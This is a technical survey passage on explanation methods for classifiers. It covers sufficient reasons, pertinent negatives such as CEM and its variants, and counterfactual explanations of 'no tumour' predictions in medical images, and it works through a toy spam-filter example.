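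They trained tree-based models on three datasets, two about loans and one about wine quality, and tested up to 4,000 unfavourable decisions from each. The alternative baselines were the whole training set, all examples with a different label, and all examples with a different prediction. Counterfactual SHAP led to the smaller change more often than each alternative on all three datasets, and this advantage tended to grow with the number of features that could be changed. Its changed inputs were also closer to real data. An explanation took about 0.6 milliseconds for two of the datasets and 2.6 for the third, similar to the alternatives.

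The comparison was not quite even. Counterfactual SHAP worked out directions for each applicant, while the alternatives got one fixed direction per feature, based on its correlation with the outcome in the training data, so some of the lead may come from better directions rather than better attributions. No real applicants took part, and the cost measure favors the kind of comparison the method makes.

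Using real comparison cases does not make every input in the calculation realistic, because Shapley values still require mixtures of cases, such as one applicant's income with another's debts. C and A avoid this problem because they differ in only one word. Near neighbours probably produce fewer odd mixtures than distant ones. However, the best number of neighbours ranged from 10 to 100, depending on the dataset, and 100 neighbours may include some that are not very near.

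### Letting the other features vary

We can also test an explanation's features against many possible values of the other features instead of a single baseline, as Bassan and colleagues do with probabilistic and robust sufficient reasons. Fixing the features in a probabilistic reason preserves the predicted class with probability at least 1 − δ as the other features vary, while fixing those in a robust reason preserves it throughout a chosen domain. When that domain is all 16 messages, the smallest robust reason is the absence of "prize" for B and the presence of both "invoice" and "meeting" for C.

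The absence of "prize" is also the smallest robust reason for the other seven messages without that word, including the empty message. The explanation is correct for all eight, but the recipient can't learn from it how they differ. For example, it leaves out that "invoice" counts against spam in B.

A probabilistic reason can be more specific. If all 16 messages are equally likely, 75% of them are not spam. That share is 87.5% among messages with "invoice", 62.5% among those with "winner", and 100% among those without "prize". With δ at 20%, the presence of "invoice" and the absence of "prize" are each a smallest reason for B. The test rejects both the empty set and "winner", which a simple minimum size had accepted. With δ at 25%, the empty set passes again. This method requires choosing δ and the distribution, just as the earlier one required choosing the baseline.

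Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, discuss robust reasons for an admissions decision. Luna has passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and is not a first-time applicant. The classifier admits her, and there are four minimal sufficient reasons for the decision. One is that she passed the exam, comes from a rich hometown and is not a first-time applicant. Like the reason for B, it includes the absence of a property. All four include the rich hometown, and the classifier would have rejected her without it. Giving only one reason would not show that the hometown was essential.

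The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Darwiche and Ji therefore work with a single logical formula, called the complete reason, from which a program can derive all of them. For decision trees, they show how to construct this formula directly. Finding the shortest sufficient reasons from it is still hard, although their algorithm was fairly fast in tests.

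### Explanation size and computing cost

Bassan and colleagues named their method of training a network to report its own reasons sufficient subset training, or SST. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared it with three methods that search for a reason after training: Anchors, sufficient input subsets (SIS) and a gradient-based search. The last three columns below give the share of test images for which the selected pixels keep the class when the others change in the stated way:

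| Method | Pixels selected (%) | Small changes (%) | Random values (%) | Black (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.51 | 91.06 | 16.06 |
| SIS | 2.35 | 98.08 | 90.72 | 46.10 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 | 97.56 | 94.11 | 16.72 |
| SST, small changes | 1.42 | 99.28 | – | – |
| SST, random values | 0.65 | – | 99.11 | – |
| SST, black | 23.69 | – | – | 96.52 |

The pixels that Anchors selected were sufficient for almost every image when the other pixels changed slightly, but for only 16% of images when the other pixels were turned black. Whether an explanation counts as correct can therefore depend more on the replacement values than on the method that found it.

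Robust reasons can be small if the input is allowed to change only slightly, despite the common objection that they must be large to withstand everything. In the MNIST result, about 11 of the 784 pixels were enough, but each pixel could move by at most 0.12, and an accurate network usually keeps its class under such changes anyway. With changes this small, the empty set can again be a robust reason. If each feature of B could move by only 0.12, the score would rise by at most 0.43, to −0.67, so B would have an empty robust reason even though the filter is far from constant over all messages.

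The results for text support the objection more strongly. Bassan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge film reviews. When a mask token replaced the other words, SST selected 29% of a review on average. When random words replaced them, it selected 50%, probably because random words can push the prediction towards the other class. On SNLI, the shares were 39% and 54%. The mask token may also be a less artificial baseline than black pixels, because it appeared throughout BERT's original training.

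Bassan and colleagues suspect that black pixels led to larger explanations on MNIST because they produce inputs unlike the training images. SST partly addresses this by including such inputs in training. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and the robust version needs even more because it searches for the most damaging changes. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by less than one point on the two text tasks. Once trained, the ImageNet network produced an explanation in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the other methods took between two and four and a half minutes. But these explanations describe the newly trained network, so SST can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

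For existing models, accepting a slightly larger set does not make the search easy. Bassan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a baseline or probabilistic reason within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, for n features and any ε above 0. This is a very weak guarantee, since the whole input is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty reason. These are worst-case results, and a practical search may still do well on ordinary inputs.

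### How much the baseline changes the explanation

Two baselines can give unrelated attributions for the same prediction. Stiller and colleagues found this in a model of fluid flowing through porous ground, which takes a permeability map as its input. With a zero baseline, removing a cell makes it impermeable, so the attributions concentrate on the cells that let fluid reach the point of interest. When they used the map's average permeability instead, the attributions spread over the whole map. The median correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.24. For a model of a substance spreading through a porous material and sticking to it, it was −0.02.

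Their faithfulness score measures how well the attributions predict the model's output when random parts of the input are removed. It was above 0.9 out of 1 for their method with both baselines. Each set of attributions was accurate for its own kind of removal, so a high score was not evidence of which kind was appropriate. Stiller and colleagues recommend reporting the baseline with the attributions, and avoiding zero where it is physically impossible or would change the problem, as it does for permeability.

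The choice of baseline matters much less when the baselines are similar. In Stiller and colleagues' heat data, the average is close to zero, so the zero and average baselines are almost the same. For a linear model, switching from baseline b to baseline b′ changes the attribution of feature i by wᵢ(bᵢ − b′ᵢ). "Invoice" is missing from both the empty message and A, so its attribution in C is −0.9 with either baseline. "Prize" is in A but not in the empty message, so its attribution drops from 1.4 to 0 when A replaces the empty message as the baseline.

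## Pertinent negatives: reporting what is absent

Removing words from message B ("winner" and "invoice") never turns it into spam, but adding "prize" does. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which searches both for additions like this one and for parts of the input that are enough by themselves for the original prediction.

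The idea of a pertinent negative comes from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no chills and coughs up no sputum, a doctor will most likely diagnose flu. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the chills and sputum are pertinent negatives because their absence favours flu over pneumonia.

For a classifier, a pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to keep the class, much like a sufficient set. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class. For message B, "prize" is a pertinent negative because its absence supports the decision "not spam". A feature with a negative attribution is different because it is present and counts against the decision, as "winner" does in B. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that people who ask why an input got its class mostly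 want supporting evidence.

### The two optimisation problems

CEM treats 0 as "no signal", so a black pixel counts as absent. Let x₀ be the original input and δ a list of numbers, one for each feature. In the search for a pertinent negative, δ is what the program adds to x₀. In the search for a pertinent positive, δ is the part of x₀ that it keeps. Let lead(x) be the model's score for the original class at x minus its highest score for any other class. The lead is positive when the model predicts the original class. The two problems are then:

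pertinent negative: minimise c·max{lead(x₀ + δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

pertinent positive: minimise c·max{−lead(δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

For a pertinent negative, the first term falls as the original class's score drops relative to the other classes, and for a pertinent positive, it falls as that score rises relative to them. The term stops falling at −κ (kappa), so a margin larger than κ does not reduce it further.

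The next two terms keep δ small. ‖δ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in δ, pushes many entries to exactly 0. ‖δ‖₂², the sum of their squares, discourages large entries.

The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on real digits rebuilds digits well and other pictures badly, so its error is a rough measure of how unrealistic a picture is. Dhurandhar and colleagues set the term's weight, γ, to 0 when they have no good autoencoder.

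The program tries nine values of c, the weight of the class term, and runs 1,000 optimisation steps for each. If no candidate meets the class requirement, the program multiplies c by 10. It returns the candidate with the smallest size penalty among all those that meet the requirement.

### When the pertinent positive is empty

Suppose there is no autoencoder term and the blank input gets the original class with a lead of at least κ. At δ = 0, the size terms are 0 and the class term is at its minimum, so the total is −cκ. Any other δ has a higher total, because its class term is at least as high and its squared size is above 0. So δ = 0 is the only solution, and tuning c and β cannot change that.

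Let the spam filter's score for "spam" be f(x) and its score for "not spam" be 0, so "not spam" leads by −f(x). For the empty message, this lead is 1.0, so when κ is 1.0 or below, the pertinent positive is empty for all 12 messages that the filter classifies as not spam.

An autoencoder can change this, because the total at δ = 0 then includes γ‖AE(0)‖₂², the penalty on the autoencoder's output for a blank image. If that output contains faint strokes, a δ that looks like a digit may have a lower total than the blank. The user then sees a plausible digit as the pertinent positive, but its strokes are there because they lower the autoencoder penalty, and the classifier would have predicted the same class without them.

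### A higher kappa asks a different question

Raising κ above the blank input's lead also rules out the empty solution. The table shows the smallest sets of whole words that reach each margin:

| κ | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| above 1.0, up to 1.5 | {invoice} | {invoice} or {meeting} |
| above 1.5, up to 1.9 | {invoice} | {invoice} |
| above 1.9, up to 2.4 | none | {invoice, meeting} |
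| above 2.4 | none | none |

These words are sensible, but κ, like a target score, shifts the question from the class to the filter's confidence. With κ at 1.5, for example, the words must produce a lead of at least 1.5. The filter's own lead is only 1.1 for B and 0.2 for C, so {invoice} explains more certainty than the filter had about either message. For C, any κ that rules out the empty set is more than five times the message's own lead.

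The right value also depends on the scale of the scores. If the filter outputs probabilities, the empty message has a lead of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and no lead can exceed 1.

### Which messages have a pertinent negative

The search for a pertinent negative starts from the original input, so the class of the blank input does not matter. For B, adding nothing (δ = 0) fails because it leaves the class unchanged. The only words the program can add are "meeting", which lowers the score to −1.6, and "prize", which raises it to 0.3. The pertinent negative is {prize}, so the user learns that B stayed out of the spam folder because it lacks that word.

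Some messages have no pertinent negative, though. C already contains all four words, so there is nothing to add. The table covers all 12 messages that are not spam:

| Words in the message | Pertinent negative | Removal counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| none; "winner"; "winner" with "invoice" (B); "winner" with "meeting" | {prize} | none |
| "invoice"; "meeting" | {prize, winner} | none |
| "prize" with "invoice" | {winner} | {invoice} |
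| "prize" with "meeting" | {winner} | {meeting} |
| "prize", "invoice", "meeting" | none | {invoice, meeting} |
| all four (C) | none | {invoice}, {meeting} |
| "invoice" with "meeting", with or without "winner" | none | none |

Eight messages have a pertinent negative and four have a removal counterfactual. Only two have neither, so running both searches covers many more messages than running either alone.

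No single κ gives B both a pertinent negative and a non-empty pertinent positive. Adding "prize" gives "spam" a lead of only 0.3, so B has no pertinent negative when κ is above 0.3, but its pertinent positive stays empty until κ exceeds 1.0. A developer who raises κ to avoid empty positives should therefore use a separate, lower value for the negatives.

### Pertinent negatives as counterfactuals

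Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, reduce the search for a pertinent negative to a problem that already had fast solutions. They look for the smallest change that gives the input another class y′:

minimise ‖δ‖₁ such that class(x₀ + δ) = y′

If x′ = x₀ + δ, this becomes a search for the input x′ closest to x₀ among those with class y′, which is the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation. This version needs no κ, β or γ.

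However, δ can now be negative, so the search may remove features as well as add them. For B, the answer is still {prize}. For C, the answer is to remove "invoice" or "meeting", both of which are present. Allowing both kinds of change also covers the last two messages in the table. For instance, the one with "winner", "invoice" and "meeting" becomes spam if "prize" replaces "invoice". But users can no longer infer from the name "pertinent negative" that the explanation is about something missing, so the program has to state which features it added and which it removed.

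Artelt and Hammer also discuss the empty pertinent positive. For linear models, they give an exact method that sorts the features by how strongly they support the class and selects them in that order until the score is on the right side of the threshold. For a message in the default class, the constant alone puts the score there, so the method selects no words. They consider such a pertinent positive uninformative and recommend reporting only the pertinent negative. As alternatives, they suggest fixing some features or limiting how many the search can turn off, but neither helps with B.

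Artelt and Hammer tested their method on four small datasets and left out every input with the same class as the zero vector, so the results apply only to the other classes. With logistic regression, the pertinent positive always had a single feature, although the datasets had between 4 and 30. They want the two halves of an explanation to share few features, and they describe the overlap in their tests as small. For logistic regression, though, the average overlap was one feature, so both halves used the same one. We should expect this from a linear model, because the feature with the largest weight needs the smallest change in both searches.

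### Tests on digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues first applied CEM to the MNIST digits, with a network that classified 99.4% of test images correctly. In one example, a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 would have made it a 5. In another, a line would have turned a 4 into a 9. The autoencoder made such strokes thicker and easier to recognise. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the results make sense.

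The second test used invoices that a large company had labelled as low, medium or high risk. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a network on them and asked experts to judge explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each predicted risk level. The experts accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7% of its pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of the supporting features from LIME and 88.2% of those from LRP, a method that passes relevance backwards through a network. The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 45 invoices, so they may be averages over several experts.

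One low-risk invoice had a high amount, but the vendor was registered with the company and had an official business number. CEM gave the registration and the number as pertinent positives, and a vendor in a country with a high risk of corruption as the pertinent negative. An expert agreed that such a vendor would have raised the risk, given the high amount. Such agreement shows that an explanation fits what experts know about invoices, but the network may still have used other features.

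The published examples include a non-empty pertinent positive for each of the three risk levels. The network must also assign one of these levels to an invoice with no warning signs or other recorded events. If that invoice is the baseline, an exact search with κ at 0 should have returned the empty set for at least one of the examples, because this test used no autoencoder. In that case, either κ was high enough to prevent this, or the search stopped before it found the smallest solution.

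The third test explained a network that used brain scans to distinguish autistic people from others. The explanations for ten people mostly agreed with earlier research on autism. But the two groups were almost equal in size and the network was right only about 61% of the time, so the agreement is weak evidence that CEM explains a network well.

On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. The program returns only candidates that meet the class requirement, so this 100% success rate is a check that the program works. An empty pertinent positive for B would also count as a success.

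### Invisible changes and too many answers

A pertinent negative can resemble an adversarial example, an input with a small change that people may not notice but that changes the model's answer. CEM adapts methods from research on adversarial attacks. Dhurandhar and colleagues respond that attacks can add and remove features at the same time, while CEM allows only additions in one search and only removals in the other. This narrows the search but still allows CEM to add a few faint pixels.

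Requiring realistic results is a better defence. CEM does this with the autoencoder, and Artelt and Hammer require the result to lie where the training data are dense. On another set of digits, they found that a few pixels, or none, were often enough to keep the class, while the density requirement produced recognisable digits. Both defences can return a larger change than necessary. A user who wants to understand a decision will probably prefer the realistic change, but a developer looking for weaknesses may learn more from the smaller one.

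An input can also have many pertinent negatives, which is one reason Martens and Provost explained only non-default decisions. CEM reports only the closest one. For a medium-risk invoice that could have moved to low or high risk, CEM reported the change to high risk because it was smaller. Dhurandhar and colleagues concede that a pertinent negative is most useful when the classes are similar, as flu and pneumonia are. A list of everything that a picture of a microwave lacks compared with an aeroplane would not be useful.

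Users still can't tell from one pertinent negative how many others there are. For B, {prize} is the only minimal addition, but a filter with thousands of words might have hundreds of others that are just as small.

### Deciding what counts as absent

CEM can only "add" a feature if someone has decided what its absence looks like, so the baseline still matters.

*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) adapts CEM to tabular data in a method called MACEM. Each feature has a base value that represents "nothing of interest here". Ideally the user chooses these values. Otherwise, MACEM uses the median for numeric features and the most common value for categorical ones. Moving a feature away from its base value counts as adding something, and moving it closer as removing something. MACEM needs only the model's output probabilities,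 so it works for models such as decision trees.

For one rejected loan application, the pertinent positive showed that the bank's model would have refused the loan even if the applicant had had less credit card debt and had not needed a co-applicant. The pertinent negative was more money in the applicant's current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants, which together would have led the model to approve the loan.

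Whether a pertinent negative exists can depend on the base values, even when the filter and the message stay the same. Suppose most messages to a company contain "invoice", so the base value for that word is 1. Deleting "invoice" from C then counts as an addition, because it moves the feature away from its base value. The deletion raises the score to 0.7, which the filter classifies as spam, so C now has a pertinent negative.

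Base values don't prevent empty pertinent positives either, because the same derivation applies with base values in place of zeros. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that a model may classify a blank image with high confidence, even though many explanation methods assume that such an image contains no information.

Two experts, one in finance and one in the science of smell, each rated 50 randomly chosen explanations without knowing which method had produced them. For decision trees, the finance expert accepted 41 pertinent positives and 39 pertinent negatives from MACEM, compared with 34 and 15 from LIME. The smell expert's ratings were similar. LIME does not look for pertinent negatives, so the researchers built substitutes by resetting the features that supported the class. These substitutes changed the class in only 9% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset and model, so they were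 a fairly weak comparison for MACEM.

The Python library alibi includes a version of CEM that lets the user choose the "no information" values. Its documentation, Seldon's *CEM*, uses −1 for digit images, which is below the value of a black pixel, so darkening a pixel always counts as removal. For other data, the library can use each feature's median or mean from the training set, but Seldon calls this naive and recommends using knowledge of the field instead. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem* sets both κ and γ to 0 by default, so neither a margin nor an autoencoder prevents an empty pertinent positive. A user should therefore run the model on the "no information" input first and request only the pertinent negative if the predicted class matches the original prediction.

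### Colour images and text

In a colour photograph, any colour can be the background, so there is no obvious value for an absent pixel. CEM would count brightening an object against a white wall as an addition, even though this can make the object disappear. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines addition through attributes that people recognise, such as glasses or a smile. Its method, CEM-MAF, uses a network that generates realistic images, and searches for an image in another class that has a few more attributes and none taken away. To explain why a network classified one face as a young, smiling man, CEM-MAF added makeup, a fringe and a second hair colour, which changed the prediction to an old, smiling woman. The search sometimes takes attributes away, because doing so is only penalised, not forbidden.

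Luss and colleagues also tested a network that distinguishes seven kinds of skin lesion. They divided each image into 200 patches and reported results with κ at 5.0. Even so, the pertinent positives for ordinary moles contained a single patch, which they attribute to the data being heavily biased towards moles. The network may predict a mole even when the whole image is masked, in which case the one patch is little evidence about the lesion. They suggest that very small pertinent positives can help identify untrustworthy classifiers. But a sound classifier also has a default class, so a developer should check the prediction for the masked image before drawing that conclusion.

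In a user study, 200 people rated explanations of face images. CEM-MAF scored slightly higher than LIME and Grad-CAM, mainly because of the pertinent negatives. The pertinent positives scored about the same as Grad-CAM. However, participants saw the pertinent negatives as text and the other explanations as highlighted images, so the format may account for some of the difference.

Text has no background colour to serve as a baseline, but words can be inserted into it. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) presents CAT, which inserts, replaces or deletes words until the predicted class changes. Its counterfactuals, like those of Artelt and Hammer's version, therefore need not be additions. A language model proposes words that fit the sentence, and other classifiers identify which topics the edit added or removed. In a headline about the file-sharing company Kazaa,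 CAT replaced "File" with "Salary", and the prediction changed from technology to sports. The topic classifiers placed the edited headline closer to baseball and hockey, which suggests that the model now treated Kazaa as a team.

CAT changed the class of all 500 test inputs from each of four datasets. Chemmengath and colleagues also had 75 people guess the original class from the explanation, which tests understanding more directly than asking for ratings. The participants guessed better with CAT than with two earlier methods.

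More recent user research has focused on counterfactuals in general. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants compared original inputs with counterfactuals in tables that highlighted the changed features. Each participant rated 12 examples for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. A similar study could show people message B with "prize" added, along with its empty pertinent positive, then ask them to predict how the filter would classify other messages.

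## Explaining absence in image classifiers

Message B lacks only two of the spam filter's four words, so a program can try adding each of them. A brain scan that a classifier labels "no tumour" has far more possible additions, because a tumour could have had any shape and appeared almost anywhere. For the same reason, no region of the scan stands out. Masking parts of the scan rarely changes the label, because a masked region usually doesn't look like a tumour either.

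*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) applied two explanation methods to a model that looks for nodules in thyroid scans. When the model found no nodule, both methods still produced a picture, which highlighted the corners and borders of the scan. The paper takes this as evidence that the model did not concentrate on anything inside the image. But a clear nodule in the middle would presumably have changed the output, so the middle mattered too. The highlights were in the same places when the model had missed a real nodule, so a doctor could not use them to find its mistakes.

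### One definition for "tumour" and "no tumour"

Chockler and Halpern argue that the same definition of explanation works for both labels. An explanation is a set of pixels with particular values, and two numbers measure how good it is relative to a population K of images:

- **β, for sufficiency:** the share of images in K that get the label once we give these pixels these values, as for a probabilistic sufficient reason.
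- **α, for necessity:** among the images in K that already have these values and this label, the share in which at least one of the pixels belongs to an actual cause of the label.

For independent pixels, an actual cause is a minimal set of pixels whose change could have led to a different label. An explanation must reach a chosen threshold for both α and β, and no smaller part of it may reach both.

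The spam filter can show how the two measures work together. If K contains all 16 messages and they are equally likely, the candidates for explaining why B is not spam score as follows:

| Candidate explanation of B | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| no features | 0 | 0.75 |
| "winner" is present | 0 | 0.63 |
| "meeting" is absent | 0 | 0.63 |
| "invoice" is present | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| "prize" is absent | 1 | 1 |

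Any minimum for α above 0 rules out the empty set, because the empty set has no feature that could belong to a cause. It also rules out "winner", because deleting that word makes a message look less like spam and is never part of an irreducible change that turns a message into spam. The absence of "prize" gets the highest possible values, because no message without "prize" is spam and every way of turning such a message into spam includes adding that word.

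The result for "invoice" is less convincing. Seven messages with "invoice" are not spam, and in six of them deleting the word is part of some irreducible change to spam. The exception is B, where adding "prize" is enough to make it spam. "Invoice" therefore gets a high α as an explanation of B's label even though it isn't part of any actual cause of that label. Both measures are averages over K, so they can be high even when the pixels don't matter in the image being explained.

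An explanation that must guarantee the label for all possible images needs no separate test of necessity. Chockler and Halpern prove that necessity then follows from sufficiency and minimality, as long as the pixels are independent and some image gets a different label. They found no obvious similar result for explanations that only have to work most of the time, which is why α matters for those explanations.

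### The population behind the numbers

The choice of K can decide whether an explanation counts as good. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "cat", with the pixels of the cat's head as the explanation. For this example they use a stricter version of α, which requires that altering the head alone changes the label. If every image in K shows a whole cat, the classifier may recognise each one by its body, and α is then 0. K therefore has to include images in which only the head is visible.

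Rare conditions cause a different problem. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so in a typical population nearly any pixel value has a β above 0.99 for "no tumour". α can be high too. Suppose a pixel is part of a tumour in one scan and has a different value in the scan we want to explain. Changing it and the other tumour pixels to their values in the first scan will typically produce the label "tumour". By these measures, one dark pixel would be an excellent explanation of why the patient has no tumour, and Chockler and Halpern agree that this is absurd.

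They propose taking K from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring both α and β to be very close to 1. If 40% of those scans were labelled "tumour", for example, an ordinary pixel would have a β of only about 0.60. An explanation with a β of 0.95 would have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that make a tumour there improbable. But a hospital and a screening programme would draw K from different populations, so they could get different explanations of the same scan from the same classifier.

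### Pointing to suspicious regions

Chockler and Halpern compare their definition to how an expert radiologist would explain "no tumour" to a colleague. The radiologist might point to the most suspicious regions and say why the features there are harmless. Sufficiency corresponds to the claim that certain pixels cannot be part of a tumour, and necessity to saying which pixels would have to look different if there were one.

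Chockler and Halpern suggest setting a low minimum for β to make an explanation concentrate on suspicious regions, so that the smallest explanation covers only the likeliest sites. This conflicts with their solution for rare conditions, which needs a β close to 1. They also suggest restricting K to images in which all other regions are white or another neutral colour. That avoids the conflict, but someone has to decide in advance which regions are suspicious, and the neutral colour is a baseline like any other. White would be risky for these brain scans because tumours look light on them, as Chockler and Halpern mention elsewhere.

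The comparison also leaves out part of what makes the radiologist's explanation useful. A radiologist can identify a bright spot as a blood vessel, while the definition gives only a list of pixels and their values.

### Turning the definition into an algorithm

Exact explanations take too long to compute for all but very small images, so tools such as ReX work down a ranking of the pixels. Chockler and Halpern see no obvious ranking for "no tumour", because a tumour can appear in any part of the brain and all pixels are equally important. They write that no existing tool can explain absence, but that claim is too strong if pertinent negatives count as explanations.

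If the size of the smallest tumour that the model recognises is known, a grid of small dark patches can explain the absence of a tumour, as long as the gaps between patches are too small for one to fit. For a scan of 200 by 200 pixels and round tumours at least 15 pixels across, about 400 patches, spaced 10 pixels apart, would be enough. But a model may also respond to smaller marks that are not tumours, and the grid would not exclude those. The approach doesn't work for cats, because they come in too many colours for any patch to exclude one.

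Chockler and Halpern left a full algorithm to later work. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) presents one, with a tool called nito that treats the model as a black box. Nito prepares an explanation template from the model and a dataset, then projects the template onto each new scan. According to the ReX documentation, the algorithm builds on ReX explanations. The paper reports tests of nito on several medical datasets with solid tumours and discusses general image classifiers only as a possible extension.

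The definition led to a working tool, at least for solid tumours. But nito computes the template before it receives the scan, so much of the explanation probably describes the model and the dataset rather than the scan. The absence of "prize" had the same limitation, since it explained eight different messages equally well.

### Building a counterfactual image

In their 2026 paper on medical counterfactuals, Kelly and colleagues change the scan instead of masking it, looking for a small edit that makes the classifier switch from "healthy" to "diseased". To decide where to look, the algorithm borrows a location from a similar scan that the classifier already labels as diseased.

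The preparation takes place once for each classifier. ReX computes an explanation for every positive image in a reference set, which can come from the training data, and stores it. For a new scan x with a negative label, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the positive image closest to x. Kelly and colleagues use the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values.
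2. Retrieve the stored explanation of that image. Collect the values of its pixels, remove duplicates and sort them.
3. Find the centre of the explanation and place a small rectangular mask at the same position in x. A clinician can choose another position.
4. Move each pixel under the mask one step towards the nearest value in the sorted list, and run the classifier.
5. If the label is still negative, take a larger step. Continue until the label changes or the new image is too far from x.
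6. If the label has not changed, start again with a larger mask.

When the label becomes positive, the algorithm can smooth the edges of the edit before it returns the image. The published version doesn't run the classifier again after smoothing, so a user should check that the label is still positive. If no mask makes the label positive, the algorithm returns nothing.

The mask grows here to allow more changes, whereas the masks in ReX hide pixels. The result is only approximately minimal, because the algorithm tries one position and a smaller edit elsewhere might also work.

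Kelly and colleagues emphasise that every change can be traced to evidence from the classifier's own explanations. That is true of the pixel values, but sorting them discards their arrangement. A bright ring and a bright disc could produce the same sorted list. The explanation shows that certain pixels in a certain pattern were enough for the classifier to predict "diseased", so their brightness alone isn't necessarily evidence of disease.

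Features that are sufficient in one input may also be too weak in another. For a spam message with only "prize", the sufficient set is {prize}. Adding "prize" to a message that contains only "invoice" gives a score of −0.5, which is still not spam, and changing the class would require adding "winner" too. ReX tests its pixels against a masked background, so they can likewise be too weak against healthy tissue. The larger steps and masks help because they let the algorithm continue after a first attempt fails.

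### Results for brain scans and skin images

The brain data consisted of 3,929 image slices from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The skin data consisted of 1,250 images of benign and malignant lesions. Kelly and colleagues used existing classifiers for both. They tested every image with a negative prediction, including false negatives, because a clinician would not yet know which predictions were wrong.

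They compared their method with two that generate new images. GANterfactual uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network is trained to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. MoPaDi uses a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. They counted a result as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original.

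The best version of the new method used complete explanations, whose pixels are both sufficient and necessary for the positive label. It achieved these results:

| | Brain scans | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 560 | 277 |
| Success rate | 85% | 67% |
| Maximum LPIPS distance | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Maximum SSIM distance | 0.20 | 0.21 |

LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. SSIM measures structural similarity, but its score is reversed here so that a lower value means a smaller difference. On both datasets, the method had the highest success rate when only small distances were allowed.

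Both generative methods overtook it on the skin images when larger distances were allowed, as did a simpler method that pasted the complete explanation from the nearest positive image into the original. In the published skin examples, the pasting replaced the whole lesion, so the result gave little information about the lesion that the classifier had judged benign.

On the brain scans, the GAN changed the label in most cases, but none of its images was within the maximum L1 or L2 distance from the original. Kelly and colleagues had set that maximum at the 99th percentile of distances between images in the dataset. The diffusion model also changed labels successfully, but its images were much further from the originals than the new method's.

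This comparison favours local edits. GANterfactual and MoPaDi can alter the whole image, and small differences in every pixel add up to a large L1 or L2 distance. Both also ran with default settings, and tuning might have brought their images closer to the originals. The result still supports the narrower claim that making a small edit doesn't require training a generator.

Kelly and colleagues found another weakness in the GAN by measuring how much its results varied. The results were much more alike than the original images, which suggests that the GAN had learned one standard change for almost every input. The diffusion model's skin images were also more alike than the originals, but its brain scans were more varied. Kelly and colleagues suspect that shortcuts in the classifier may have contributed to the GAN's behaviour. If so, the standard change could help a developer identify the shortcut.

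The new method depends on its reference images, so if a kind of tumour rarely appears among them, the algorithm has few suitable values to transfer. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

### Auditing without clinical realism

Many of the edited scans don't look like real disease. Kelly and colleagues argue that they don't need to, because the purpose is to audit the classifier. If a small grey smudge with no medical meaning turns "no tumour" into "tumour", a developer should know. A generator might replace the smudge with a convincing tumour and hide the weakness. Its image would also depend on what the generator had learned about tumours, so the developer could not tell how much of the change was needed to alter the classifier's prediction.

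This is a good argument for using unrealistic images to find faults, but an auditor also needs realistic ones to find out whether the classifier recognises actual tumours. A network can respond to an artificial smudge and still classify real scans well. The edit may also just be an adversarial example, which wouldn't explain why this scan got a negative label.

The argument is strongest for a scan with a tumour that the classifier missed. Kelly and colleagues show such a scan, on which a doctor had marked the tumour. A user can restrict the edit to the marked region and see how much the region has to change before the label becomes "tumour". A small change would suggest that the classifier almost detected the tumour, while a large one would suggest that it responds to something quite different.

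Audits can also find clinically important faults by editing tissue. *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* presents HIPPO, which modifies patches of tissue in microscope slides. The paper found that models that detect the spread of breast cancer may overlook small tumours, and that tissue without a tumour can mislead them. It also found that attention maps, a common way of showing what a model focuses on, often highlight regions that do not directly affect the prediction.

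### How a neuron can encode an absence

An edited scan shows one change that would have reversed the label. It doesn't show how the network represents the absence of a tumour in the first place. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study this inside the network. They define a concept as a family of input patterns with the same effect on a neuron, such as pictures of dog snouts. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an input x, if adding the concept lowers its activation:

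activation(x with the concept) < activation(x without the concept)

The spam filter's score for "not spam" is −f(x), or 1.0 − 1.4·prize − 0.8·winner + 0.9·invoice + 0.5·meeting. This score encodes the absence of "prize" and "winner" because adding either word lowers it.

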